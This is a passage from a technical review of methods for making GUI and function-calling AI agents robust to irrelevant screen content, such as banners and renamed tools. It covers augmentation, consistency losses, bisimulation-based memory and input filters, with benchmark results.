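Simulated websites address several of these shortages. Cao and colleagues generated a small web app for each training task, modelled on mini-apps inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Agents trained only in the generated apps completed 42.28% of 149 tasks in the real mini-apps, compared with 40.94% for agents trained in the real ones and about 36.9% for the starting model. The two trained agents differed by only two tasks, so the generated apps worked about as well as the real ones, with roughly a tenth of the waiting time.

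The generated apps also give more reliable rewards, because code can check the app's stored data. On real apps, a vision-language model often has to judge success from screenshots. When Cao and colleagues used both checks on their best agent in generated apps, the model judge passed 71.81% of the tasks and the code passed 48.99%. The judge's mistakes could lead a bisimulation method trained on its scores to represent equivalent screens differently.

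Code can award partial credit too. For the task of ordering a beef burger without onions, one formula gives half the reward for having a burger in the basket and half for having no onions. A designer could run this check after every step instead of only at the end. But an empty basket also earns half the reward, the same as a burger with onions, so even an exact check can be a misleading measure of progress.

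Simulated sites could also provide the matched pages that invariance methods need. Wang and colleagues built 94 mock web apps whose contents a program can set. Their mail app can start with an empty inbox or a large backlog without any change to its code. Similarly, an experimenter could load one list of kettles and prices with many different banners. This would produce exact pairs for contrastive learning and several environments for causal methods. The experimenter could also measure the denoising factor, which requires observations with the same relevant state and different noise.

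The bisimulation rule requires comparing the effects of different actions. Saved states help because they let an agent try several actions from the same point. Chai and colleagues restored a browser, including its memory, in about 3 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 11 to 16 seconds. The restored copies may still behave differently if they depend on outside services or timing.

A simulated site contains only the distractors its builders include. Cao and colleagues told their code-writing model to place distracting items beside the target so that search tasks wouldn't be trivial. These items resemble the invented products in Ma and colleagues' recommendation test more than they resemble a pop-up that covers the page. A GUI agent trained on one kind of distractor may handle other kinds poorly, as Dr. G did with distractors unlike its training overlays.

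## Does training on altered interfaces make agents robust?

Simulated websites could supply pairs of pages that differ only in their irrelevant content. The closest experiments so far have instead restyled or zoomed web pages, cropped screenshots, renamed software tools or shortened the agent's history. Adding altered screens to the training data helped in some of these experiments but not others. Comparing the agent's behaviour across versions usually added another one or two percentage points.

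### Why screens need equivariant augmentation

Alterations that work for robots can turn a GUI agent's correct training examples into wrong ones. On the kettle page, a random crop can remove the button to buy the kettle, leaving no correct place to click. A random colour change can make a red warning look like ordinary text, or a greyed-out button look active. A shift preserves this information but moves the button, so a click at the original position misses it.

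DrQ and similar methods assume that an alteration doesn't change the value of any action. On a screen, the condition has to let the action change along with the image:

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), κ(a)) for every state s and action a

Here τ alters the screenshot and κ makes the matching change to the action. If τ moves the page down, κ moves a click down by the same distance and leaves typed text unchanged. The condition for robots is the special case in which κ leaves every action unchanged.

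*ScreenHaystack* (2026) describes one such alteration, which shifts the whole screenshot so that pixels leaving at one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The box marking the correct place to click moves by the same amount. The researchers added 23,392 altered examples to about 101,000 ordinary ones, partly to put targets in areas of the screen where models tend to miss.

Moving the click to match the altered screenshot is not always enough, because the instruction must also remain accurate. If a shift moves a button off the top of the screen and back in at the bottom, "the button above the email field" no longer describes it. Recolouring a green button causes the same problem for "click the green button".

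### Restyled and zoomed web pages

*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes affect grounding. It took 390 single steps from archived web pages and used four versions of each page: the original, one with a random visual style and shuffled buttons, one zoomed out to 70%, and one with smaller text. Each step had a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

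They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, three models with the same base and different later training. Each model answered both with and without writing out its reasoning first. For each altered version, this gives 12 comparisons with the original and 4,680 pairs of answers:

| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss of accuracy | Significant losses |
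|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Restyling and zooming changed the outcome about equally often, but restyling corrected almost as many answers as it made wrong, so average accuracy alone would make the models look nearly invariant to style. The flip rate is more relevant to a user whose favourite shop has just been redesigned.

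Restyling probably didn't cause all of these flips. Wang and colleagues report accuracies of both 63.0% and 63.3% for the same unmodified UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so some answers seem to vary between runs. About 20% of answers to relational instructions flipped after restyling, compared with about 10% for direct ones. The software picks the nearest element as a landmark after altering the page, so shuffling the buttons may have changed the relational instruction too.

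The models' errors after zooming out are a clearer failure of equivariance. Everything on the page shrinks and moves, but the models sometimes clicked where the target would have been at the original size.

### Fine-tuning on altered pages

An obvious remedy is to train on the altered pages. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small correction to it. The size of the correction depends on a setting called its rank. At rank 8, training adjusted about 3 million numbers, equal to 0.042% of the number in the original model.

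None of the training sets improved the model on average. Its accuracy on unaltered pages was 63.3% before training, 63.1% after training on 6,500 altered examples, and 61.4% after three passes through about 25,000. The training didn't make the model more robust either. Before training, the 70% zoom lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points on direct instructions and 5.4 on relational ones. After the longest training, the drops were 5.9 and 5.8 points.

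The first drop is too small to mean much, since 0.2 points is about three answers out of 1,560. The second is larger, but repeated passes through the data may explain more of it than the amount of data does. Accuracy was 62.9% after a single pass through 25,000 altered examples. It was the same after training on 25,000 ordinary examples from existing datasets, which suggests that the training method was partly responsible, not just the alterations.

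These results are therefore weak evidence against augmentation in general. A correction of this size may be too small to teach a new spatial skill, and Wang and colleagues say they have shown only that this standard recipe fails. The recipe also treated each altered page as a separate example, so training never compared the model's answers on two versions of the same page.

The third model in the study, GTA1-7B, suggests that a different kind of training can improve accuracy without reducing sensitivity to scale. Its developers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B further using reinforcement learning, with a reward for clicking inside the target. GTA1-7B followed 65.8% of the relational instructions correctly on the original pages, compared with 35.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But zooming out still lowered its accuracy on those instructions by 7.9 points, the largest such drop of the three models.

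### Comparing clicks across crops

GTA1's developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the differences in reward. If r is the reward for one answer, its advantage is:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a model clicks eight times and hits the button six times, with a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of 0.58 and each miss has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes clicks with positive advantages more likely. If all eight clicks hit or all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

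This happens often in grounding because a model tends to give nearly the same coordinates every time it sees the same screenshot. With the usual training, fewer than 5% of the groups in *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contained both hits and misses.

VISTA replaces the repeated screenshot with eight different crops of it. Each crop normally keeps 90% of the width and height and must contain the whole target. The method then recalculates the target's position on the model's scale of 0 to 1,000:

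new x = 1000 × (old x − left edge of the crop) / width of the crop

If the target is 400 pixels from the left and a 900-pixel-wide crop starts at 60, the target's new position is 1000 × 340/900, or about 378. With the crops, around 20% of groups contained both hits and misses. A model that hits the button in some crops and misses it in others learns from the difference, so the training favours equivariance even though no loss directly penalizes disagreement between crops.

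The method also adds the correct answer to a group, but only if at least one of the model's own clicks was right. Without this condition, a group of eight misses would have a standard deviation of zero, and the added answer would get an enormous advantage. Qiu and colleagues found that removing the condition lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 57.8%.

They tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-VL-8B, using ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of small targets in professional software:

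| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.6% |
| Imitating correct clicks | 59.8% |
| Imitation with augmentation | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 63.4% |
| GRPO with augmentation | 64.0% |
| GRPO with crops grouped together | 64.3% |
| GRPO with the correct answer added | 64.8% |
| VISTA | 65.8% |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO itself. Grouping the crops gained only 0.3 points over ordinary augmentation, or about five of the benchmark's roughly 1,600 examples. Once the crops were grouped, adding the correct answer gained another 1.5 points.

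VISTA had a larger effect on consistency. Qiu and colleagues compared the original screenshot with eight random crops for each of 250 training examples. The flip rate was 17.28% for the untrained model, 8.31% after GRPO and 5.80% after VISTA. The share of examples that the model got right in every view rose from 87.63% with GRPO to 92.42% with VISTA. But both the examples and the type of crop were used in training, so the comparison doesn't test unfamiliar changes such as zooming out.

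The crops only remove a strip from the edges of the screen, which may contain an advertisement or something the agent needs. The method always keeps the target in view but may cut out landmarks that an instruction mentions. Removing only a tenth of the width and height limits how much is lost.

### Restyled phone screenshots

Restyling a screenshot should be simpler than cropping it, because the correct place to click doesn't move. *Imagine to Act* restyles phone screenshots using a prompt for three to five changes to each one, such as a new header colour, different icons or a dark theme, with no change to the layout or wording. An image-editing model called Infinite-Dreamer then produces the altered image. The model can also generate sequences of imagined screens for new tasks.

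The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B on different combinations of data and measured how many AndroidWorld phone tasks it completed:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30.17% |
| Restyled and imagined screens | 39.37% |
| Real screens | 42.67% |
| Real and imagined screens | 44.83% |
| Real and restyled screens | 47.41% |
| All three | 48.28% |

Adding restyled screens to the real ones raised success by 4.74 points, more than adding the imagined sequences did. By contrast, restyled web pages did not help UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the type of interface and how well the starting model already handled it. The phone experiment also measured success on whole tasks, where an agent can recover from a bad click.

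The gain doesn't show that the agent became invariant to style. The researchers did not train a comparison agent on the same number of extra unstyled examples, and they did not test the agent on matched pages in old and new styles. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Training on generated screens also reduced click accuracy. On the harder of two separate tests of recorded steps, the share of clicks that landed inside the target fell from 77.0% to 64.7% for the model trained only on generated data. For the smallest third of targets, it fell from 67.5% to 46.7%. Of the misses, 97% were more than 50 pixels outside the target.

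One possible cause is that the image editor moves elements it should leave in place. If it redraws a button 20 pixels lower and the training data keeps the old coordinates, the agent learns to click in the wrong place. *Imagine to Act* lists changed element boundaries as a possible explanation but doesn't isolate their effect, and the imagined sequences could also be responsible. Changing a page's style through its code avoids this risk, because the program can look up the button's new position.

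Even a perfect restyling can change something relevant to the task. If the instruction is to switch the phone to dark mode, converting the screenshot to a dark theme may make the task look already finished.

### Matching actions across renamed tools

The most direct test of a consistency loss comes from agents that use software tools through text rather than a screen. Such an agent receives a user's request and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and arguments, and writes a call to one of them. Renaming a function doesn't change what it does, but it can make an agent that has learned to rely on the name perform much worse.

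AgentLM-7B, a model trained on recorded agent runs, shops on a simulated site called WebShop with two actions, "search" and "click". When experimenters renamed these to "find" and "press", its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026, *One Task, Many Interfaces*).

Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR) first replaces every name with a neutral one. A function such as forecast(city, date) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02), with its description unchanged, so the agent has to read the description to learn what the function does. The agent sees the same neutral names when it is in use, and a small program translates its calls back to the original names.

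For training, CIPR then builds a second version of each list:

1. It gives every function a degraded twin, a copy that is worse in some stated way. The description may say that the twin is slower or deprecated, or the twin may lack an argument that the task needs.
2. It gives all the functions new neutral names.
3. It shuffles the functions and their arguments.

The software builds the altered list from the canonical one, so the correspondence between their functions is known. The loss uses this correspondence to compare the agent's choices by function instead of by name. As in the earlier comparison of two kettle pages, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here of the agent's choices under the altered list from its choices under the canonical one.

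Making no call also counts as an action. A twin exists only in the altered list, so its canonical probability is zero. The formula divides by this probability, so the method replaces zeros with a tiny number to keep the penalty finite.

Suppose the agent, given the canonical list, chooses the forecast function with probability 0.8, a map function with 0.1 and no call with 0.1. Under the altered list, the forecast function's probability falls to 0.5. If the other 0.3 moves to the map function, the penalty is about 0.32. With the tiny number set to one in a million, the penalty rises to about 3.5 if the 0.3 moves instead to the forecast function's deprecated twin. The loss therefore strongly discourages the agent from choosing an option that appeared only when the interface changed.

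CIPR calculates this penalty in two ways. One version keeps the agent's written response fixed and changes only the names in it. The other lets the agent write a separate response for each list and compares its average choices, since different tools can call for different reasoning. Training holds the canonical choices fixed and moves the altered choices toward them. It also keeps the ordinary reward for correct calls, which prevents the agent from becoming consistently wrong.

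### How much the consistency term adds

Tajdini and colleagues tested the method on 2,501 function-calling problems with 13 kinds of change that the training had not included. The table shows the share of fully correct calls for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | Original problems | Typos and distractor tools | Cost or speed, preference stated | Cost or speed, no preference | Average of the three changes |
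|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Standard, tested with canonical names | 70.7% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 33.5% | 49.5% |
| Varied interfaces | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| CIPR | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% | 56.1% |

CIPR's average is 15.5 points higher than standard training's. Of that gain, 8.9 points come from using canonical names at test time, 4.7 from training on varied interfaces and 1.9 from the consistency term. On the newer Qwen3.5-4B, the average was 76.4% after standard training, 79.7% with varied interfaces and 80.7% with CIPR. Canonical names alone lowered that model's average by 3 points, so hiding names doesn't always help.

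Nearly all of the gain comes from the cost and speed tests, in which the correct function gets a new name and a more expensive or slower copy keeps the familiar one. An agent that chooses by name therefore picks the wrong copy. This is clearly a mistake when the user asks for the cheaper option, but when the user states no preference, either copy would do the job, so the low scores in that column are harder to interpret as failures.

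The distractor tools are closer to irrelevant content on a screen, and they did little harm even without CIPR. Adding an unrelated function with a name similar to the correct one's lowered the standard model's accuracy from 73.3% to 72.5%. On typos and distractors together, CIPR scored 72.2% and standard training 71.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

The choice of alterations mattered more than the consistency term. When the user asked for a cheap or fast option, removing the term lowered accuracy from 53.6% to 51.7%, while removing the twins lowered it to 48.1%. Training with one added near-copy instead of the twins and shuffling lowered it to 43.7%, worse than standard training with canonical names. A poorly chosen alteration can replace one misleading cue with another. This agent had learned to go by position, and it was right 70.8% of the time when the correct function came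 first but 16.5% when the costlier copy came first.

On WebShop, canonical names alone brought the original agent's reward back to 75.7. After training with CIPR, the agent scored 81.0 with canonical names and 76.0 when it saw "find" and "press" directly. The training made the agent robust to uninformative names but not to false ones. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of "search" and "click", the original and trained agents both scored zero.

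Results on longer tasks were less encouraging. In simulated airline and retail conversations, Qwen3.5-4B scored higher with standard training than with CIPR, both on the original tools and under every group of changes. The samples were small, with 50 conversations for the original airline tools. CIPR also made the model somewhat more likely to describe the tools and then stop without calling one, because the consistency term is also satisfied when the model calls no tool under either version of the tools.

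### Consistency with a shorter history

Irrelevant content can also remain in a GUI agent's history, such as an advertisement in an old screenshot. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a consistency loss to train a phone agent that depends less on old screenshots.

The agent receives its two previous screenshots and actions along with the current screen. During training, one pass through the model keeps the whole history, while another discards the old screenshots after the sixth of 36 layers. The second pass keeps the old actions, which have absorbed some information from the screenshots by then. A KL term trains this shortened pass to match the full pass's response probabilities.

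The table shows the share of steps the agent got right on three collections of phone tasks, always with the shortened history:

| Training | AndroidControl | AITW | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened run only | 44.89% | 45.62% | 43.21% |
| Both runs | 48.70% | 49.23% | 47.09% |
| Both runs and the KL term | 51.03% | 50.78% | 48.68% |
| Also varying the history length | 52.40% | 51.91% | 50.11% |

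The KL term added between 1.6 and 2.3 points. This is close to its effect in CIPR, although the two methods compare different things.

Zhou and colleagues also report that a longer history sometimes makes an agent worse, and they suggest that irrelevant information is the likely reason. For each training example, they gave the agent zero, one or two earlier steps and compared the average reward over eight attempts at each length. The best length varied between examples. However, averages over eight attempts vary by chance, so some examples would appear to go better with a short history even if length made no difference.

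The consistency term doesn't teach the agent to ignore misleading content in its history, because the full run is the reference. If an old advertisement leads the full run to the wrong button, the term trains the shortened run to choose that button too. Only the reward for correct actions discourages this. The current screen, including any banners and pop-ups, is the same in both runs, so matching them doesn't teach the agent to ignore that content either.

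### Appearance and irrelevant content

Most of these alterations change how an interface looks or how much of it the agent receives. Only CIPR adds options that the agent should pass over:

| Work | What changes | Does the right output change? | Irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Style, button order, zoom, text size | Yes, when the target moves | None added |
| Qiu and colleagues | Crop of the screenshot | Yes, the click moves | Some removed at the edges |
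| *Imagine to Act*, restyled screens | Colours, icons, theme | It should not | None added |
| Tajdini and colleagues | Names, order, extra functions | Yes, the name changes | Inferior copies of the tools added |
| Zhou and colleagues | Old screenshots | No | Some removed from the history |

An agent can be robust to every style change in this table and still follow a towel coupon, because none of these changes trains it to choose between the coupon and the kettle. The *AgentHijack* experiment addressed that choice more directly by retraining on desktop tasks with pop-ups and other disturbances, but it also added a second model and had no consistency loss.

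CIPR's treatment of twins suggests how such a loss could work on a screen. A simulated shop could show the kettle page with and without the coupon banner and match the buttons across the two versions. The page without the banner would be the reference, so clicking the banner would have a reference probability of zero, as calling a twin does in CIPR. The loss would penalize any probability that moved to that click. Comparing clicks by element would also work when the banner pushes the buttons down the page.

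The designer would still have to check each pair against the instruction. If the user wants the coupon code, the page without the banner doesn't contain it and can't serve as the reference. A pop-up that covers the buy button causes a similar problem even when the user wants the kettle. The close button exists only on the altered page, so the loss would penalize the agent for correctly pressing it.

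## Can bisimulation tell a GUI agent when two screens are the same?

An agent can learn from experience without retraining if it keeps a memory of what it did and what happened. To use that memory, it has to recognize screens it has seen before. If it recognizes too few, it starts afresh on almost every attempt. If it treats different screens as the same, it may repeat a click that only worked on another screen.

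*Action Conditioned Bisimulation For GUI Agent Memory* uses bisimulation to decide whether an agent's memory should treat two screens as the same. It compares what followed the agent's earlier clicks instead of how the pages look. On ten small web tasks, this memory raised the success rate from 72.3% to 78.2%, while a memory that merged pages by appearance did not help.

### Pages that look alike but respond differently

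Many systems decide whether two pages are the same by comparing their contents. *SynWeaver* (2026), which generates training tasks for web agents, first compares the pages' addresses and then the rows of their accessibility trees, after removing all digits. Two kettle pages that have the same address and differ only in price would therefore count as the same. *ActionEngine* (2026) merges pages with the same interface structure, so two forums with different posts share one state.

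Tabs are a difficult case for comparisons like these. On a page with three tabs, clicking the second opens new text, but clicking it again does nothing. The page before and after the first click may differ only in which tab is highlighted and in a paragraph of text. An agent that treated these as the same screen would mix the results of a useful click with those of a useless one.

### Recording clicks in a comparable form

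The memory stores each step as a page, an action and the page that followed. Names and element numbers change between attempts, so it stores each action as a template. If one instruction says to click "Donetta" and the next says to click "Chery", both clicks become "click the element named in the instruction". Without templates, pages from different attempts would have no actions in common, so the rule could never merge them.

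For each action on each page, the method then calculates how often the action led to success, failure and progress. Progress means reaching a page with no recorded way back. An agent can switch between tabs forever, so counting every page change as progress would reward it for going back and forth.

### The distance between two pages

If the agent has tried action a on both page s and page t, the distance for that action is:

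d_a(s, t) = average difference in the three outcome rates + γ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, compares where an action leads from each of two pages. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of reaching each group of pages. The discount γ is 0.8. The distance between two pages is the largest d_a among the actions the agent has tried on both, and the pages can merge if this distance is at most 0.30.

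Suppose clicking the second tab leads to group X 90% of the time from one page and 70% of the time from another, and otherwise leads to group Y. If the click has the same outcome rates on both pages, the distance between the pages is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so they can merge. If the click instead always leads to Y from the second page, the distance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is too large to merge them. When a click always succeeds on one page and always fails on the other, the outcome rates alone make the distance at least 2/3.

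If the agent hasn't tried any of the same actions on two pages, the distance between them is infinite, so missing evidence doesn't count as agreement. The rule is still weaker than full bisimulation, which compares every action, because the agent has often tried only one action on a page. Merging is also transitive, so if page A matches B through one action and B matches C through another, all three end up in the same group, even if the agent hasn't tried the same action on both A and C.

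A page the agent has just reached has no recorded actions yet, so the method groups it by how the agent got there. It assigns the page to the group that the same action from the same previous group has most often led to.

### Repeating the comparison

The method works in rounds, like the calculation of the bisimulation metric. It forms the first groups from the outcome rates alone. Each later round recalculates the distances using the current groups and merges any pairs within the threshold. It stops when nothing changes or after six rounds.

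The exact procedure for bisimulation starts with one large group and splits it, but this method only merges. Switching tabs usually doesn't end the task, and the agent can switch back, so the published formulas give zero for all three outcome rates. The first round can therefore group the tab pages together regardless of where their clicks lead, and no later round can separate them.

The second term can only increase a distance. If the first round uses the same threshold as the others, the later rounds merge nothing more, and the term has no effect. The experiments may have used a procedure that differs from the formulas, but the published formulas don't show how the method could separate pages by where their clicks lead.

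### How the instruction enters the rule

Two pages can merge only if they also have the same label, which has three parts:

- the instruction, with each named target replaced by a numbered slot
- the roles of all the elements on the page, such as three tabs and four links
- the slots that the agent can fill on that page, which show whether a named target is present

A page that shows the link "gravida" can therefore match a page that shows the link "mattis" if each page's instruction asks for the link shown. On the kettle page, the agent's experience of buying kettles would stay separate from its experience of copying coupon codes.

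Like goal-conditioned bisimulation, the rule compares pages together with their instructions. But it treats differently worded instructions as different, even when they call for the same behaviour. On the order page, for example, it would never merge a page under the payment instruction with one under the address instruction.

The experiments hardly tested this part of the label, because the memory collects each task's records separately. Farama's *click-tab-2*, the documentation for one of the tasks, lists sample instructions that differ only in the link's name, so they all become identical when a slot replaces the name.

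The label as a whole matters because, without it, the rule can merge an open menu with the same menu closed. Both screens respond to the button that toggles the menu, and each leads to the other. Once they are merged, the toggle gets a higher rating in the memory than the click that would finish the task.

The rule can ignore a distractor only if the list of roles stays the same. If the shop replaces its towel coupon with one for saucepans, the roles don't change and the rule can still merge the two pages. If the shop adds a second banner with its own link, the list changes and the rule treats the pages as different, even though the banner doesn't affect buying a kettle.

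### From merged pages to a different click

The agent in the experiments is Qwen3-8B, a small open language model whose parameters stay fixed. It names its preferred action and some alternatives. The memory scores each of these using the records from every page in the current group:

score = total result of the recorded uses / (2 + number of recorded uses)

A recorded use of an action has a positive result if it brought the agent closer to success and a negative result if it took the agent further away. An action with no records scores zero. Each step down the model's own ranking lowers an action's score by 0.015, and the agent takes the action with the highest final score.

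Suppose the preferred click results in −0.04 each time. After one recorded use, its score is −0.04/3, or about −0.013, which is still higher than the untried second choice's −0.015. After four uses, its score is −0.16/6, or about −0.027, and the agent switches to the second choice. Merging pages lets the memory collect those four uses sooner. But if the pages respond differently, the memory adds up results that should be kept separate.

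In the paper's main example, the instruction is to switch between tabs to find and click the link "gravida". The agent can reach three nearly identical pages, and only one contains the link. Without the memory, the agent alternated between the second and first tabs until it had used all eight steps. With the memory, it made the same first five clicks, but by the sixth step the group contained enough recorded failures of the model's preferred click that the agent chose another element.

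### Results on ten small tasks

The tasks come from MiniWoB++, a collection of simple web pages for testing agents. Each task had 60 episodes. In the first 20, the agents with a memory sometimes took actions other than the model's top choice to gather evidence. The last 40 episodes of each task gave 400 cases, which were the same for every agent.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 72.3% |
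| Same detours and extra model call, nothing stored | 72.3% |
| Memory, pages merged by which pages tend to follow | 72.8% |
| Memory, pages merged by appearance | 70.8% |
| Memory, pages merged by bisimulation | 78.2% |

The second row shows that neither the exploration nor the list of alternatives helped by itself. The three memories differed only in how they merged pages, so the merge rule explains the difference in their results. The bisimulation rule reduced the number of states about fivefold, compared with about twofold for merging by appearance, so its advantage didn't come from merging fewer pages.

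The improvement over the agent with no memory was 6.0 percentage points, or 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 9.0 points. The interval reflects variation between cases but not between runs, because the experiment used only one random seed.

Before the run, the researchers predicted that the memory would help only on tasks with interchangeable containers, such as tabs, menus and collapsible sections. On those tasks, success rose by 7.5 points. On the others, none of the memories changed the result of any case, but the reported figures imply that only two of the ten tasks were in this group. Most of the improvement came from tabs and collapsible sections. Results got worse on one menu task, click-menu-2, and the researchers did not find out why.

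The tasks were also very short. In the 272 cases that every agent solved, the agent with the bisimulation memory averaged 1.70 steps and the agent with no memory averaged 1.81. All the agents also had a handwritten shortcut that acted without calling the model whenever exactly one visible element had the name given in the instruction, so the memory was mainly needed for finding the right tab or section.

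### Limits of a rule for memory

The method needs no training, so it avoids the problem of attaching a loss to a large pretrained model. *BiPACE* (2026) instead uses bisimulation while training language agents, to group steps from different attempts before estimating which actions helped.

But the memory doesn't change the model's input, so Qwen3-8B still receives the whole page, including any banners. If it clicks on the towel coupon, the memory can use that failure to favour a different click when the same page or a similar one comes up again, provided the model lists a better alternative. The memory can't help on a page unlike any in its records.

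The rule also can't separate two identical screens, because it treats identical observations as one state from the start. *The GUI Is Not the State* (Liu, Jin et al., 2026) collects 800 pairs of such screens from Android apps. In each pair, the same action has different results because of something the screen doesn't show, such as the clipboard's contents or an earlier change to a file.

Given only the current screen and action, three models that predict the next screen could not get both halves of any pair right. With the best of the existing agent memories, they got 31% to 37% of the pairs right. A model trained to work out the hidden facts from the history raised this to between 60% and 77%. In this situation, a merge rule can help an agent only if the agent has its history.

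Merging screens by appearance isn't always harmful, either. In *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent*, Luo, Beechey and colleagues (2026) merged phone screenshots whose image embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9. Their memory graph raised success on 13 tasks from 34.19% (40 of 117 attempts) to 45.30% (53 of 117), though the evidence is limited by the small number of attempts.

This memory gives the model written descriptions of what the agent tried on similar screens and whether it worked. The model can disregard a description that doesn't fit the current screen. The MiniWoB++ memory instead combines its records into a single number, so the model has no record of which page a result came from.

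How much to merge also depends on how the groups will be used. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for merging pages in software that explores websites to find faults. Strict rules, which kept more pages separate, suited programs that systematically work through a map of the site, while rules that merged more pages suited programs that use reinforcement learning.

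### Bisimulation as a reason to keep a fact

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, an agent for text environments that stores facts instead of groups of pages. After each episode, a language model extracts short facts, such as "(0,2) is a hole" in an environment where the agent crosses a frozen lake with hidden holes. In the next episode, the agent uses these facts to predict the results of several possible actions, up to three steps ahead.

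Bisimulation provides the motivation. If situations with the same observation and facts lead to similar rewards and next situations, an agent can plan with the facts and lose little. For an ideal agent with a perfect model of the simplified problem, the loss is at most:

2ε/(1 − γ) + planning error

Here ε is the largest one-step difference between situations that the facts treat as the same. LWM-Planner plans with γ = 0.99. At that value, an ε of 0.005 allows a loss of 1, which is the whole reward for crossing the lake. Holt and colleagues don't measure ε, and they present the formula as motivation, not as a guarantee for their agent.

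LWM-Planner replays the episode with each proposed fact and keeps the fact only if it improves the model's predictions of what happened next. In a small check, a stricter version of this filter kept a true fact about a hole and rejected two false claims about the same square. It also rejected "The sky is blue", which was irrelevant and changed no prediction.

The predictions can include the next observation as well as the reward, so the filter could also keep the fact that a shop shows a towel banner on every visit, even when the user only wants a kettle.

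Chittepu and colleagues, who searched for programs that shorten an agent's history, instead judge information by whether it affects task success. They argue that an agent with a shorter record may act differently as long as it succeeds about as often, and they prove that meeting this looser requirement never takes a longer record than matching the original agent's behaviour. Under their test, the banner can be left out if doing so doesn't reduce success.

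The facts themselves account for much of LWM-Planner's benefit. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, agents earned reward each time they completed a task within a fixed number of steps:

| Agent | Average total reward | Tasks solved at least once | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored facts | 5.00 | 100% | 35,530 |
| Facts only | 8.53 | 98.5% | 74,419 |
| LWM-Planner: facts and planning | 10.42 | 91.8% | 827,931 |

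Adding facts raised the total reward by 3.53, and planning ahead added another 1.89 but used about eleven times as many tokens. The full method completed tasks more often within the limit but left more of them unsolved. None of these tests included a screen or measured how agents respond to distractors.

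## Can a filter that reads the instruction do the job instead?

A designer can filter an agent's input instead of training the agent to ignore irrelevant content. The filter uses the instruction to identify what the task needs from the current observation, then removes or weakens the rest. An early example is Peng and colleagues' method, which showed a robot only the objects GPT-4 had selected. Because the instruction determines what stays, the same filter could keep the price list for a user who wants a kettle and the banner for a user who wants the coupon code.

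The best evidence comes from robots that follow written instructions. Filters have prevented large drops in performance when a scene contained objects that resembled the target. On screens, most of the measured gains are in speed.

### Painting out look-alike objects

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, placed a filter in front of such policies without retraining them. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", the filter works as follows:

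1. It reads the target (the spoon) and the destination (the towel) from the instruction. These two and the robot arm form the safe set.
2. A segmentation model outlines the spoon and the towel. It separately outlines anything on a list of likely distractors, such as spatulas, forks and knives.
3. The filter subtracts the safe outlines, plus a margin, from the distractor outlines.
4. An inpainting model fills what remains with plausible background.

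The segmentation model may mistake a spatula for a spoon. The filter therefore subtracts the model's highest confidence that an object is a distractor from its confidence that the object is the target. If the model gives a spatula 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference is −0.3 and the final score is (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. The filter treats only the object with the highest final score as the spoon.

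Song and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm with 18 distractors that resembled the spoon. The policy was π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, and each result covers 200 attempts:

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% |
| Full filter | 77.5% |
| Without protection for the robot arm | 73.0% |
| Without the check on the target | 65.0% |
| Flat colour instead of inpainting | 56.5% |

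Without the check, the filter sometimes painted out the spoon. Covering the distractors with flat patches of colour did even more harm, although it hid them just as well. An edit can therefore disturb a policy even when it removes the right things.

The policies consistently did worse with the filter than without it when the robot had to put a carrot on a plate. Moderate clutter slightly helped the unfiltered policies on this task. Song and colleagues suggest that cluttered scenes resemble the policies' training data and provide visual landmarks, and that inpainting sometimes distorts the scene. They did not test these explanations separately.

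The filter takes 4.9 seconds to prepare one clean background at the start of an attempt, then reuses it for the rest of that attempt. This works only if the distractors stay where they are. Most clicks change the screen, so a GUI agent would have to run a filter like this at almost every step.

### Showing only the objects the task needs

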